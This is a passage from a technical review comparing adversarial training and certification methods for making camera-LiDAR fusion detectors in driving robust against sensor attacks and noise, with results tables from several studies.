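Wang and colleagues suspected that single-sensor training had failed because it attacked only one sensor, so they repeated the training with both inputs altered in every step. One version altered the whole image and the whole point cloud, and the other altered only the parts inside cars' bounding boxes. They then tested the YOLO detectors only with attacks on one sensor at a time, so these results don't show how well the detectors resisted the joint attacks used in training.

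On Waymo, early fusion did better after joint training than its unhardened version under full-image and full-LiDAR attacks, although the team concedes that the gain "isn't especially striking". Camera-only hardening had made the same detector worse under most full-image attacks, so adding the LiDAR attack to training turned a loss into a small gain. Late fusion had improved under full-image attacks after camera-only hardening, but after joint training it did worse than the unhardened model under both kinds of image attack.

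Every jointly hardened fusion detector did better than the unhardened one when the LiDAR attack covered the whole point cloud, but worse when it stayed inside cars' bounding boxes. Detectors hardened with LiDAR-only training had also done worse than unhardened ones against the attack inside the boxes, because that attack barely affects the unhardened detectors.

Box-restricted joint training almost always produced a more robust detector than full-input joint training, even when the test attack covered the full image or point cloud. Wang and colleagues call this very surprising. A full-input attack can do everything a box-restricted one can and more, so training against it should have produced the more robust detector. Full-input training probably failed to find the best weights for its own objective, which is consistent with the signs of insufficient training in the single-sensor runs. The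 tests are only indirect evidence of this, because they measured mAP rather than loss and attacked one sensor rather than both.

### What joint training did to clean accuracy

The table gives mAP on unaltered KITTI data. For comparison, it includes the better of the camera-only and LiDAR-only versions of each detector.

| Detector | Unhardened | Joint, whole input | Best single-sensor, whole input | Joint, cars only | Best single-sensor, cars only |
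|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.428 | 0.422 |
| AVOD (cars only) | 0.744 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.709 |

Full-input joint training reduced early fusion's clean mAP by 11%, and box-restricted joint training reduced it by 7%. In five of the six comparisons, the jointly trained detector was more accurate on clean data than either single-sensor version. This is surprising because an attack on two sensors should be harder to train against than an attack on one. The margins are small (0.002 to 0.013) and could be partly chance, but there is no sign that attacking a second sensor during training reduces clean accuracy any further.

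One possible reason is that the attack takes only a single step. It computes one gradient and then moves the pixels and points together, so it can overshoot as FGSM did on the bent toy detector, and moving both at once gives it more room to overshoot. The joint attack would then be weaker than its two budgets allow. Running the single-step and multi-step versions of both attacks on the same frozen detector would show whether this is the reason.

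The clean-data scores also favor using the LiDAR over ignoring it when an attacker might target either sensor. The unhardened image-only detector scores 0.441, higher than early fusion after full-input joint training, but its camera is still vulnerable to attack. Hardening this detector lowers its clean accuracy so much that the jointly hardened fusion model leads by 0.078 with full-input training and by 0.066 with box-restricted training.

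### AVOD, where joint training worked best

Compared with LiDAR-only training, joint training left AVOD about as robust to LiDAR attacks and "dramatically" more robust to image attacks. Part of the image gain only recovers robustness that AVOD lost during LiDAR-only training. Joint training also gave a higher clean score than full-input LiDAR-only training, 0.672 against 0.653.

The linear model can't produce this result because the damage from camera attacks and the damage from LiDAR attacks add up to a fixed total. AVOD must have become less sensitive overall, which is possible for a deep network.

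Wang and colleagues conclude in their appendix that a fusion model needs joint training for overall robustness, but they write in their abstract that joint training "does not significantly boost adversarial robustness". Li and colleagues' description of joint training as the Wang team's countermeasure therefore fits the AVOD results but overstates the YOLO results. Li and colleagues' table of defences for combined sensors lists the Wang study as the only one based on robust training. It describes the study's target as a 3D detector tested on KITTI, although the main experiments used 2D detectors on Waymo.

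### Random noise on one sensor or both

Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD to detect cars on KITTI with each of their three recipes, then corrupted one sensor at a time and reported two metrics. The first, minAP, is the lowest of the resulting average precision scores. The second, maxDiffAP, is the largest gap between those scores, so a low value means the detector performs about equally well whichever sensor is corrupted.

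These are the results for 3D detection of the cars that KITTI classes as easy, with Gaussian noise as the corruption:

| Training | Clean AP | minAP | maxDiffAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.41 | 47.41 | 26.70 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 75.96 | 61.53 | 14.48 |
| Worst single source | 76.28 | 71.65 | 3.71 |
| Alternating single sources | 77.46 | 71.66 | 5.55 |

With only two sensors, minAP plus maxDiffAP equals the score when the less damaging sensor is noisy. For the detector trained on clean data, that is 47.41 + 26.70 = 74.11, almost as high as its clean score. For the other three detectors, it is between 75 and 77. So robust training hardly changed performance when the less damaging sensor was noisy, and nearly all the gain was in performance when the other sensor was noisy. The two metrics don't show which sensor that was.

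Worst-single-source training beat training with noise on both sensors by ten points of minAP, as the theory for random noise predicts. Alternating training did just as well, although in the linear model it is no better than training with noise on both sensors. This mismatch probably arises because the linear model leaves out the feature extractors. But on cars of moderate difficulty, alternating training fell behind worst-single-source training, with a minAP of 57.61 against 62.14. Training with noise on both sensors scored 52.72.

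The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75 × 255, or about 191 brightness levels, for each pixel value and 0.15 metres for each LiDAR coordinate. The LiDAR noise is about as large as the budget Wang and colleagues gave their attack on AVOD, but the image noise is nearly a hundred times their image budget of 2. A camera image with that much noise holds little of the original scene, so this experiment mostly tests whether a detector can work without its camera.

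### How the fusion layer changes the order

AVOD normally averages the image and LiDAR features channel by channel, so the tenth image channel can mix only with the tenth LiDAR channel. Kim and Ghosh replaced this with a latent ensemble layer that learns to combine channels from either sensor, with a penalty for using many. Without robust training, the new layer raised minAP from 47.41 to 61.97, a slightly larger gain than the original layer got from training with noise on both sensors.

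With the new layer, the ranking of the training recipes reversed. The appendix covers further variations, including a layer that concatenates the two sets of features and a form of training that needs less compute because it starts from the clean detector and updates only the layers from the fusion step onward. One test removed data instead of adding noise, keeping 16 of the LiDAR's 64 laser beams and blacking out three of every four image rows. The table gives minAP for easy cars in 3D.

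| Fusion layer | Layers updated | Corruption | Clean training | Both at once | Worst single source | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All | Noise | 47.41 | 61.53 | 71.65 | 71.66 |
| Average | Fusion onward | Noise | 47.41 | 52.72 | 62.46 | 70.09 |
| Ensemble | All | Noise | 61.97 | 74.24 | 68.16 | 68.63 |
| Ensemble | Fusion onward | Noise | 61.97 | 68.08 | 67.98 | 62.76 |
| Ensemble | All | Missing data | 61.70 | 65.74 | 73.33 | 64.77 |
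| Concatenation | Fusion onward | Noise | 31.23 | 68.21 | 64.39 | 44.25 |

Each training recipe comes first in at least one set-up. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because a model that concatenates its inputs and adjusts only the fusion weights is the closest of the six to the linear model. In that row, training with noise on both sensors beat worst-single-source training by about four points, and the alternating recipe did badly. Worst-single-source training looks better on moderate cars, where it comes first in four of the six set-ups, though its lead in the concatenation set-up is only 0.6 points.

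Most of the confidence intervals in the study are under half a point, but they come from scoring the detectors five times with fresh noise. They don't measure the variation between training runs, which may be at least as large as some of the reversals.

The concatenation model also had the highest clean score of the unhardened detectors, 78.40, but the lowest minAP, so choosing a fusion layer by clean accuracy would have meant choosing the least robust one.

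Kim and Ghosh also tested the detectors with both sensors noisy. With the ensemble layer, training on that same condition worked best, as one would expect, scoring 74.24 against 67.69 for worst-single-source training. With the averaging layer, it scored lowest of the three recipes, at 61.26 against 69.33 for worst-single-source training and 71.63 for the alternating recipe. The paper attributes the low score to corrupted feature extraction combined with the limits of the averaging layer.

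### Single-source training against deliberate attacks

Noise is easier to withstand than an attack that searches for the worst change. One KITTI experiment applies single-source training to such attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues used a 2D detector with three inputs: the camera image, a depth map from the LiDAR and a second depth map estimated from stereo cameras. They attacked one input at a time with ten-step PGD. One baseline for their own method was the latent ensemble layer, trained on clean data and on attacks against each single input. Another used a gated layer, which scales each sensor's features by a factor that depends on the input. The scores are average precision for cars at medium difficulty.

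| Detector | Clean | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated features, clean training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| Ensemble layer, single-source attacks | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
| Gated layer, single-source attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |

The ensemble layer lost 22 points on clean data and remained nearly useless under attack. It did somewhat better for pedestrians and cyclists, but its scores for them under attack all stayed below 25. The gated layer did much better after similar training, so the way a network combines its sensors again mattered at least as much as the training recipe. The attack was strong, with a budget of 16 out of 256 for every input, eight times the image budget in Wang and colleagues' training.

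Yang, Lin and colleagues never attacked several inputs at once, so these results don't show that single-source training is worse than joint training. The results suggest, however, that the gains from noise training in Kim and Ghosh's tables are weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

### Training against one object that both sensors record

Tu and colleagues trained their fusion model, MMF, against the rooftop object they had used to attack it. They kept a single object throughout training and updated it five times for each update of the detector. Building a new object for every frame would have been too slow, because each step requires simulating laser beams and rendering an image. In another version, they added feature denoising layers to the image branch, which smooth each feature by averaging it with similar ones elsewhere in the image.

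| Defence (XENITH) | Cars missed | False objects | Either failure | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 84.64% |
| JPEG compression | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 84.52% |
| Adversarial training | 7.83% | at least 7.14% | 14.97% | about 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 83.97% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by more than two thirds and lowered precision on clean data by about half a point. Adding denoising cut the success rate by another four points. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from the image, didn't help. The team guesses that an adversarial object that has to work from many distances and angles doesn't rely on fine detail.

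With denoising, the defence reduced missed cars by 92% but false objects by only 36%, so false objects account for most of the attacks that still succeed. (The lower bound in the table follows from the other two figures, since every successful attack causes at least one of the two failures.) Part of the cause is that MMF wrongly matches image features to distant LiDAR points, which adversarial training does not correct. Tu and colleagues think a lasting fix needs fusion layers that take account of 3D geometry, the surrounding scene and when the LiDAR recorded each point.

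The headline figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The paper's main text doesn't include whether the team optimised a new object against each hardened detector. If they reused the old one, some of the drop comes from testing with an object that wasn't optimised against the hardened detector. The team also didn't train a detector against a single-sensor attack, although they had already optimised objects against the image alone when measuring the attack. Targeting the LiDAR as well had added almost nothing to the attack on XENITH, so training against the image-only object might have given nearly the same protection. If so, the gain has little to do with attacking both sensors.

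### Why the three studies disagree

The studies ran different subsets of the possible training regimes. All of them also included a detector with no hardening.

| Study | One fixed sensor | Both at once | One at a time | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Worst-case change to each input |
| Kim and Ghosh | No | Yes | Yes | Random noise, missing data |
| Tu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | One adversarial object |
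| Yang, Lin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Worst-case change to one input |

Only Wang and colleagues compare single-sensor with joint training, and only Kim and Ghosh compare joint with worst-single-source training. Ranking all three methods therefore requires combining a result for attacks with a result for noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in attack strength. Tu and colleagues' object has 162 vertices and a coarse colour pattern, and one design must work on every car. A detector can learn to recognise something that constrained. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker creates a new perturbation for each frame and may alter every pixel and every point.

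Clean accuracy also seems to depend on how much of the input the attack changes. Joint training lowered early fusion's clean mAP on KITTI by 11% when the attack covered the whole input and by 7% when it stayed inside cars' boxes. Training with the rooftop object lowered MMF's clean precision on XENITH by less than 1%. The detectors, tasks and datasets all differ, so this is only a loose pattern, but it fits Wang and colleagues' view that attacks on the background make a detector too cautious. Kim and Ghosh corrupted entire inputs and lost less than half a point on easy cars with the averaging layer, probably because half of their training batches were clean.

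The benefit of joint training also depends on how vulnerable the detector was beforehand. The rooftop object defeated the unhardened MMF in half of all attempts, and noise lowered AVOD's score by almost 30 points, so both had a lot to gain. Early fusion had almost nothing to gain under box-restricted LiDAR attacks, and joint training made it worse. Of Wang and colleagues' detectors, AVOD was the weakest before hardening and the one that joint training helped most clearly.

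### Bird's-eye-view fusion models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared single-sensor and joint adversarial training on BEVFusion, TransFusion or DeepInteraction. Zhu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues attacked such models but did not adversarially train them. Of the detectors in the joint experiments, AVOD is the most similar to these models because it also converts LiDAR points into a bird's-eye-view map. Its good result is mildly encouraging for the newer models, but it comes from only 118 test frames and one class of object.

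Recent work on hardening bird's-eye-view models has mostly focused on cameras. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* fine-tuned camera-based models on 500 pictures of a camouflaged car and also reports a recovery to 0.567 for a model called CVT. *RESBev* (2026), which proposes a method for making bird's-eye-view perception more robust, applies all its adversarial attacks to the camera images. Its strongest PGD setting takes 15 steps with a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255. Neither paper covers attacks on two sensors.

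Designers of fusion models have, however, adopted a method similar to single-source training, but they remove a sensor instead of attacking it. *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023) uses masked-modal training, which gives the detector only camera or only LiDAR data in a random share of steps. The paper reports no loss of normal performance, and without LiDAR the detector performs about as well as the best camera-only models of the time. *MV2DFusion* (2024) uses the camera alone in 20% of steps, the LiDAR alone in 10% and both in 70%. Its detector handles a missing sensor better and is also slightly more accurate when both work.

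In the linear model, removing a sensor resembles attacking it. If all three quantities equal 1 for the van, losing the camera lowers the score by $\beta_1 + g_1$, exactly as much as a camera attack with ε = 1. Training against the worst missing sensor would therefore split the shared weight the same way as training against the worst single-sensor attack. A deep network has an easier option, because it can detect that an input is absent and switch to the other one. An attacked image looks like an ordinary image, so it would never trigger that switch. Neither paper's missing-sensor tests include an attack, so it is unknown whether training with missing sensors, which takes little computation, gives any protection against one.

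## Methods that treat the sensors unequally

Single-sensor and joint adversarial training both fix the list of attacked sensors in advance. Some other methods instead measure how vulnerable each input is during training and focus on the most vulnerable, while others change how much the network relies on each sensor from frame to frame. Only one of the methods below has been tested against a deliberate attack on driving data, and it needs three inputs instead of two.

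### Estimating which input is weakest

VARMAT, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, attacks a network's features instead of its raw inputs. Each input, such as video or sound, first passes through its own encoder, and the attacker then shifts the numbers that come out. This avoids having to compare brightness with metres, because the budget for input $m$ is a fixed share $\lambda$ of the size of its features $x_m$:

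$$\epsilon_m = \lambda \, \|x_m\|$$

If the attacker divides the effort among the inputs in shares $w_m$ that add up to 1, the slope-based estimate of the rise in the loss, described earlier, becomes:

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\| \, \|x_m\|$$

VARMAT estimates an input's vulnerability by multiplying gradient size by feature size. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the estimates for all inputs at once.

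Suppose a driving network's camera features have size 3 and gradient 2, and its LiDAR features have size 4 and gradient 1. Vulnerability is size times gradient, so it is 6 for the camera and 4 for the LiDAR. With λ = 0.1 and a linear approximation of the loss, an attack split evenly between the two raises the loss by 0.50, one split in proportion to vulnerability raises it by 0.52, and one on the camera alone raises it by 0.60. Under this approximation, attacking only the most vulnerable input always does the most damage. Real losses are not linear, however, and a spread-out attack may do more damage when the changes are large. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the more vulnerable inputs a larger share of the attack, but not all of it. Against one adversarially trained network on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of video, speech and text labelled for sentiment, this attack cut accuracy to 53.63%, compared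 with 61.73% for an even split.

### Why penalising feature size fails

On CMU-MOSEI, training on the tilted attack left networks 12 to 46 percentage points less accurate under attack than training on evenly spread attacks did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with fast training methods that reuse information about each attack in the next epoch, since the shares keep changing. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of their four methods, the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues, reuses nothing between epochs and was still 20 points less accurate.

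Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. Penalising the full vulnerability estimate fails because the network can lower the estimate by shrinking its features towards zero. The attacker's budget is a share of the feature size, so the attack shrinks as well. Networks trained this way kept between 73% and 76% accuracy under this attack, almost as high as on clean data. Their accuracy fell to between 3% and 30% when Zhang and colleagues attacked the raw inputs, where shrinking the features does not shrink the attack.

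VARMAT therefore penalises only the gradients, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength:

$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$$

This did better in the raw-input test, with accuracies of 9.58%, 50.03%, 39.33% and 53.67% across the four training methods. Zhang and colleagues give no raw-input scores for ordinary joint training, so it is unknown whether VARMAT improves on it there. The missing comparison matters because raw inputs are what an attacker on the road can reach.

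A network can also lower the gradient penalty without becoming more robust. If its features become ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, every output stays the same. The gradient shrinks tenfold and the penalty shrinks with it, but the attacker's budget grows tenfold, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before.

Zhang and colleagues expect the penalty to balance the inputs' vulnerabilities, but it doesn't in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. There, a sensor's gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta_1^2 + g_1^2}$ for the camera and $\sqrt{\beta_2^2 + g_2^2}$ for the LiDAR. The sum of the two is smallest when the shared weight is split in proportion to the private weights, $g_1 : g_2 = \beta_1 : \beta_2$. With private weights of 1 and 2 and a shared weight of 3, the penalty leads to the split (1, 2), with sensitivities of 1.41 for the camera and 2.83 for the LiDAR.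 Worst-single-source training would lead to (2, 1), where both are 2.24. So the penalty gives the more vulnerable sensor more of the shared weight. Squaring each gradient before adding them would split the shared weight evenly instead.

Deep networks can reduce their total vulnerability as well as shift it between inputs, and the penalty helped more in these networks. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one input at a time on CMU-MOSEI, VARMAT made the most vulnerable inputs much more robust and left the others about as robust as before.

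### What VARMAT gained on video, text and audio

Zhang and colleagues added their penalty to four fast versions of joint adversarial training. FGSM-RS uses a random start, while FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse information from earlier epochs. At the stronger of two test settings, λ = 0.5, an undefended network scored 0% on CMU-MOSEI under PGD. VARMAT raised the accuracy of FGSM-RS from 55.76% to 68.49% and that of the other three by about four to five points. Clean accuracy changed by at most about a point.

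The headline improvements of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points are the best results on each of the three datasets. The 22.21-point gain was on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset with video, text and audio, under the tilted attack. The 11.19-point gain was on AVMNIST, which pairs images with audio, where accuracy rose from 1.55% to 12.74%. A network with 12.74% accuracy is hardly robust, and this one also lost more than five points of clean accuracy.

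The comparison also puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Every network was trained with λ = 0.01 and then tested against attacks 20 or 50 times as strong. A gradient penalty can flatten the loss well beyond the small region that the training attack explores, so its advantage in this test might disappear against joint training with a larger budget.

### Attacking only the weakest input

A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues resembles the choice between single-sensor and joint training. They found that video was the most vulnerable input of an undefended CMU-MOSEI network and attacked only that input during training. The table gives accuracy under PGD with λ = 0.5.

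| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all inputs evenly | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Attack only the video | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Attack all, penalise the weakest input | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| Attack all, penalise every input (VARMAT) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

Training with attacks on only the video did worse than ordinary joint training with three of the methods, by 3.9, 3.8 and 1.0 points, and better with FGSM-PCO, by 3.3 points. The test attacked all inputs, which favours networks trained on such attacks, so the gaps are surprisingly small. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the networks trained with video-only attacks performed under attacks on only the text or only the audio, which would have measured a cross-channel externality.

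The method in the third row is more interesting for an engineer who wants to concentrate on one sensor. It penalises whichever input is weakest in the current epoch, rather than one chosen at the start, and it beat ordinary joint training in all four columns. So concentrating on the weakest input seems to work better as an addition to joint attacks than as a replacement for them.

None of these experiments use driving data. The networks classify short clips, the attacks act on features, and the inputs share much less information than those from a camera and a LiDAR pointed at the same van.

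### Leaving out the input that disagrees

The method Yang, Lin and colleagues first presented in 2021 trains the network to identify which input has been attacked, rather than making each input harder to attack.

It starts from the three-input KITTI detector described earlier, in which each input has its own feature extractor. An added odd-one-out network compares the three grids of features and outputs four probabilities: that the image is the inconsistent input, that the LiDAR is, that the stereo map is, or that all three agree. The fusion layer contains four small sub-networks, called experts. Three of them each ignore one input, and the fourth uses everything. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

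$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Here $e_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability that its case applies. Suppose an attacker changes the van's pixels until the image features resemble empty road. The LiDAR and the stereo map still show a flat surface at 20 metres. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the image being inconsistent, nearly all the output comes from the expert that doesn't use the image.

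During training, the model learns to draw the right boxes on clean frames and on frames with one input attacked, and to identify the attacked input. Each attack targets the whole model, including the odd-one-out network, so the attacker can also try to make that network flag a clean sensor. The final tests use the same kind of attack.

The feature extractors stay frozen to save computation and protect clean accuracy. On KITTI they have 201.1 million parameters, and the part trained on attacked data has 6.8 million. On MOSI, a sentiment dataset, adversarial training of the entire network reached 61.2% accuracy on clean data, against 82.0% for the odd-one-out method, and did slightly better than that method under attack. But it scored 74.4% with the audio attacked, 13 points above its clean score. As with the hardened SECOND detector, this suggests that something went wrong in training or testing,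 so the result is weak evidence of how much full adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Leaving the extractors unhardened may even help the odd-one-out network, since features that an attack throws a long way off are easier to spot.

On KITTI the method did extremely well. The attack and the scoring are the same as for the ensemble and gated layers earlier.

| Detector | Clean | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
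|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Same design, random odd-one-out network | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Clean-trained detector without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

With the image attacked, the method scored 28 points higher than the gated layer, the best competing method. The second row shows that the gain comes from identifying the attacked input rather than from having several experts. The odd-one-out network was right 96.2% of the time on clean data, 93.5% with the image attacked and about 98% with either depth map attacked, compared with 25% for guessing. The method came within six points of the last row, which is roughly the best score a detector could get if it always knew which input to ignore.

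KITTI is an easy case, though, because its three inputs are nearly interchangeable. For cars at medium difficulty, the image alone scored 92.9, the LiDAR alone 87.0 and the stereo map alone 88.3, compared with 93.5 for all three, so ignoring one input lowers the score only slightly. On EPIC-Kitchens, where a network recognises actions from video, motion and sound, each input carries more information that the others lack. The method scored 31.4% on clean clips from that dataset and between 16.8% and 22.1% under attack.

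The design also rules out early fusion, since the odd-one-out network needs separate features to compare. Yang, Lin and colleagues found early fusion far less robust in preliminary tests. When one of two input video frames was attacked, an early fusion classifier's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 16.3%, while a late fusion classifier's fell from 72.4% to 46.9%. They suggest that early fusion lets the attacked input contaminate the features of the clean one. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in unhardened YOLO detectors under full-image attacks, so early fusion is not less robust in every detector.

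### When the sensors agree on the wrong answer

If a camera-LiDAR car's image shows empty road and its LiDAR shows a van, the network can detect that something is wrong, but it has no third input to help determine which sensor is at fault. It would have to identify the faulty sensor from the features themselves, for example by learning what attacked image features look like. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested only models with three inputs.

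On a real road, the third input, stereo depth, is only partly independent of the camera. A stereo depth map is computed from a pair of camera images, so a sticker on a van appears in the colour image and can distort the stereo depth as well. In the KITTI test, the attack changed the image but left the stereo map clean. A physical attack could corrupt two of the three inputs, which might then outvote the uncorrupted LiDAR.

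Attacks that use a single object are even harder to defend against, because both sensors record the same misleading shape. Cui and colleagues' altered traffic cone did the most damage when both sensors' data came from it. If both sets of features suggest that there is no cone, the sensors agree, so a consistency check can't detect the attack. As in the linear model, reweighting the sensors can't help, but making the features harder for an attacker to change can.

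After their camera-radar tests, Zhou and colleagues make the common recommendation that future systems should estimate how reliable each sensor is, monitor whether the sensors agree, and adapt the fusion when one becomes unreliable. This is sensible against an attacker who controls one sensor, but an attacker who can change both inputs independently will look for a pair of changes that agree. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work.

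### The sensor that the network prefers

A network can also come to rely on its inputs unequally without anyone intending it. Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute much of the vulnerability of their audio-visual classifiers to the slow learning from the less favoured input described earlier, which leaves that input providing only weak evidence. The final layer also gives the preferred input more weight, so an attacker's changes to that input have a larger effect on the output.

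Their remedy, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), separates how well each input distinguishes the classes from how much each input counts. In an ordinary classifier one set of weights governs both, so improving one disturbs the other. CRMT forces the vectors that represent the classes to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other, and gives each input a separate set of adjustable weights.

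Training then has two steps. The first adds a loss term that widens the smaller of the two inputs' margins. An input's margin is the gap between its evidence for the right class and its evidence for the nearest wrong one. The second step freezes everything except the adjustable weights and changes them to raise a lower bound on the size of attack the classifier can withstand. In a car, the first step would make the weaker of camera and LiDAR better at recognising a pedestrian on its own, and the second would set how much weight each sensor gets.

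The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with audio. The total length of the change is at most 0.5 in the joint attack and 1.0 in the single-input attacks.

| Training | Clean | Both attacked | Picture attacked | Audio attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Joint adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 46.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% |
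| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 60.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% |

CRMT trained without attacked data scored close to joint adversarial training under attack and ten points higher on clean clips. Adding attacked data improved every score under attack. But audio remained the weaker input. The gap between scores under picture attacks and audio attacks was 26 points for joint adversarial training and only narrowed to 23 for CRMT with attacked data.

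The gains were smaller on UCF101, which pairs colour frames with motion, and on VGGSound. When both inputs were under attack, the combined method beat joint adversarial training by half a percentage point or less on these datasets. CRMT alone scored 12.4% on VGGSound, compared with 40.9% for joint adversarial training.

These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not guarantees, despite the method's name. The bound depends on how fast each input's evidence can change, which is hard to compute for a deep network. It also assumes that each input has its own features until the last layer. Yang, Wei and colleagues point out that a transformer breaks this assumption because both inputs influence every part of it, so they applied only the method's first step to the transformer. That step raised accuracy under a joint PGD attack from 32.6% to 34.0%. Detectors such as TransFusion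 and DeepInteraction, which mix the sensors through attention layers, would face the same problem.

### Preference and weakness in driving models

Driving detectors also rely heavily on one sensor. *CCF* (2026) reports that detectors that generate candidate objects separately from the camera and the LiDAR rely on the LiDAR candidates and underuse the camera candidates during training and fusion. The sensor a detector relies on most is not necessarily the easiest to attack. DeepInteraction gets nearly all its clean accuracy from LiDAR, yet attackers beat it through the camera.

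The theory of Yang, Wei and colleagues allows for this, because their measure $\eta$ depends on both an input's weight and how easily its evidence changes. So an engineer can't find the weak sensor just by checking which one the detector relies on more.

Engineers also should not simply make both sensors contribute equally. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) argues against equal contributions because inputs differ in how much information they hold, and proposes matching each input's contribution to an estimate of its information. That work concerns learning from noisy or unreliable data, not attacks. Worst-single-source training instead balances the damage that an attack on each sensor can do. Equalizing contributions, matching them to information, and balancing attack damage can each require a different division of weight between the sensors.

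### Guarantees that cover both inputs

These results all depend on which attacks the researchers tried. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a guarantee that holds against every attack within a limit, including coordinated changes to both inputs. They describe it as the first such defence for models with several inputs.

MMCert runs the same network many times on small random samples of the input. For road segmentation on KITTI, where the network labels each pixel as road or not, each run keeps 9,000 of the camera image's 465,750 pixels but only 1,000 of the depth image's. MMCert then outputs the most common answer over 100 runs. An attacker who has changed a few pixels affects only the runs that sample them.

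If the attacker changes 10 pixels in each image, about 80% of the runs contain none of them. At worst, the other 20% all switch from the right label to the wrong one, which reduces the right label's lead by 40 points. So the label is safe if its original lead was more than 40 points, for example 75 votes to 25, with some allowance for sampling error because there are only 100 runs.

MMCert can sample each sensor at a different rate, and the same arithmetic explains why this helps. If the attacker can change 5 camera pixels and 20 depth pixels, and each run samples 5,000 pixels from each image, 76% of the runs include no changed pixels. Sampling 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image raises that to 87%. Wang, Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests and recommend taking fewer samples from the input that the attacker can change more, as long as clean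 accuracy stays high. An older method, randomized ablation, pools both inputs and samples them at the same rate. On a dataset for recognising emotions from video and audio, with 8 frames changed in each input, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips and randomized ablation for none.

The guarantee covers very few changed pixels by driving standards. With these settings, about 30 changed pixels in each image are enough for half the runs to contain one, which in the worst case can overturn even a unanimous vote. A sticker on a nearby van covers far more than 30 pixels, and PGD changes every pixel in the image. The guarantee also applies to labels for single pixels, not to boxes around cars, so it gives a driving detector no protection yet against the attacks in the earlier experiments.

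### Fusion networks built for fog and broken sensors

In 2026 several teams designed driving networks that shift their reliance between sensors when one degrades. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) modified BEVFusion in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* by splitting each sensor's features into a part that both sensors share and a part unique to that sensor. Three experts then combine these parts, one centred on the camera, one on the LiDAR and one on both, and a small router weights each expert for each frame.

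The model was trained on clean nuScenes data and tested on damaged data. With the LiDAR cut from 32 beams to one, it scored 22.8% mAP, against 11.3% for BEVFusion. In heavy fog that affected both sensors, it scored 63.9%, against 58.9%. It also scored one point higher on the clean validation set.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that works at a finer scale. Because a patch of mud on a lens ruins only some of the pixels, the network estimates the reliability of each region of each sensor and gives less weight only to the damaged regions. It learns these estimates from simulated faults whose exact location and severity are known during training. In the CARLA simulator, it outscored TransFuser, an established camera-LiDAR driving network, on a measure that combines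 distance completed with traffic violations. The scores were 42.6 against 32.1 with the camera damaged, 44.9 against 36.4 with the LiDAR damaged, and 38.2 against 24.5 with both damaged.

Neither paper tests its method against an attack, and there are good reasons to doubt that the protection would carry over. Ding and colleagues rely on the observation that fog or snow rarely destroys the shared information in both sensors at once, but an attacker would have reason to design an object that does. An attacker could also search for damage that Tao and colleagues' network barely detects. A total loss of camera signal raised the network's estimate of unreliability to 37.5 times the clean level, while a mild colour shift raised it to only 1.1 times. When both sensors were damaged, the network's attention to the LiDAR fell sharply while its attention to the camera kept growing.

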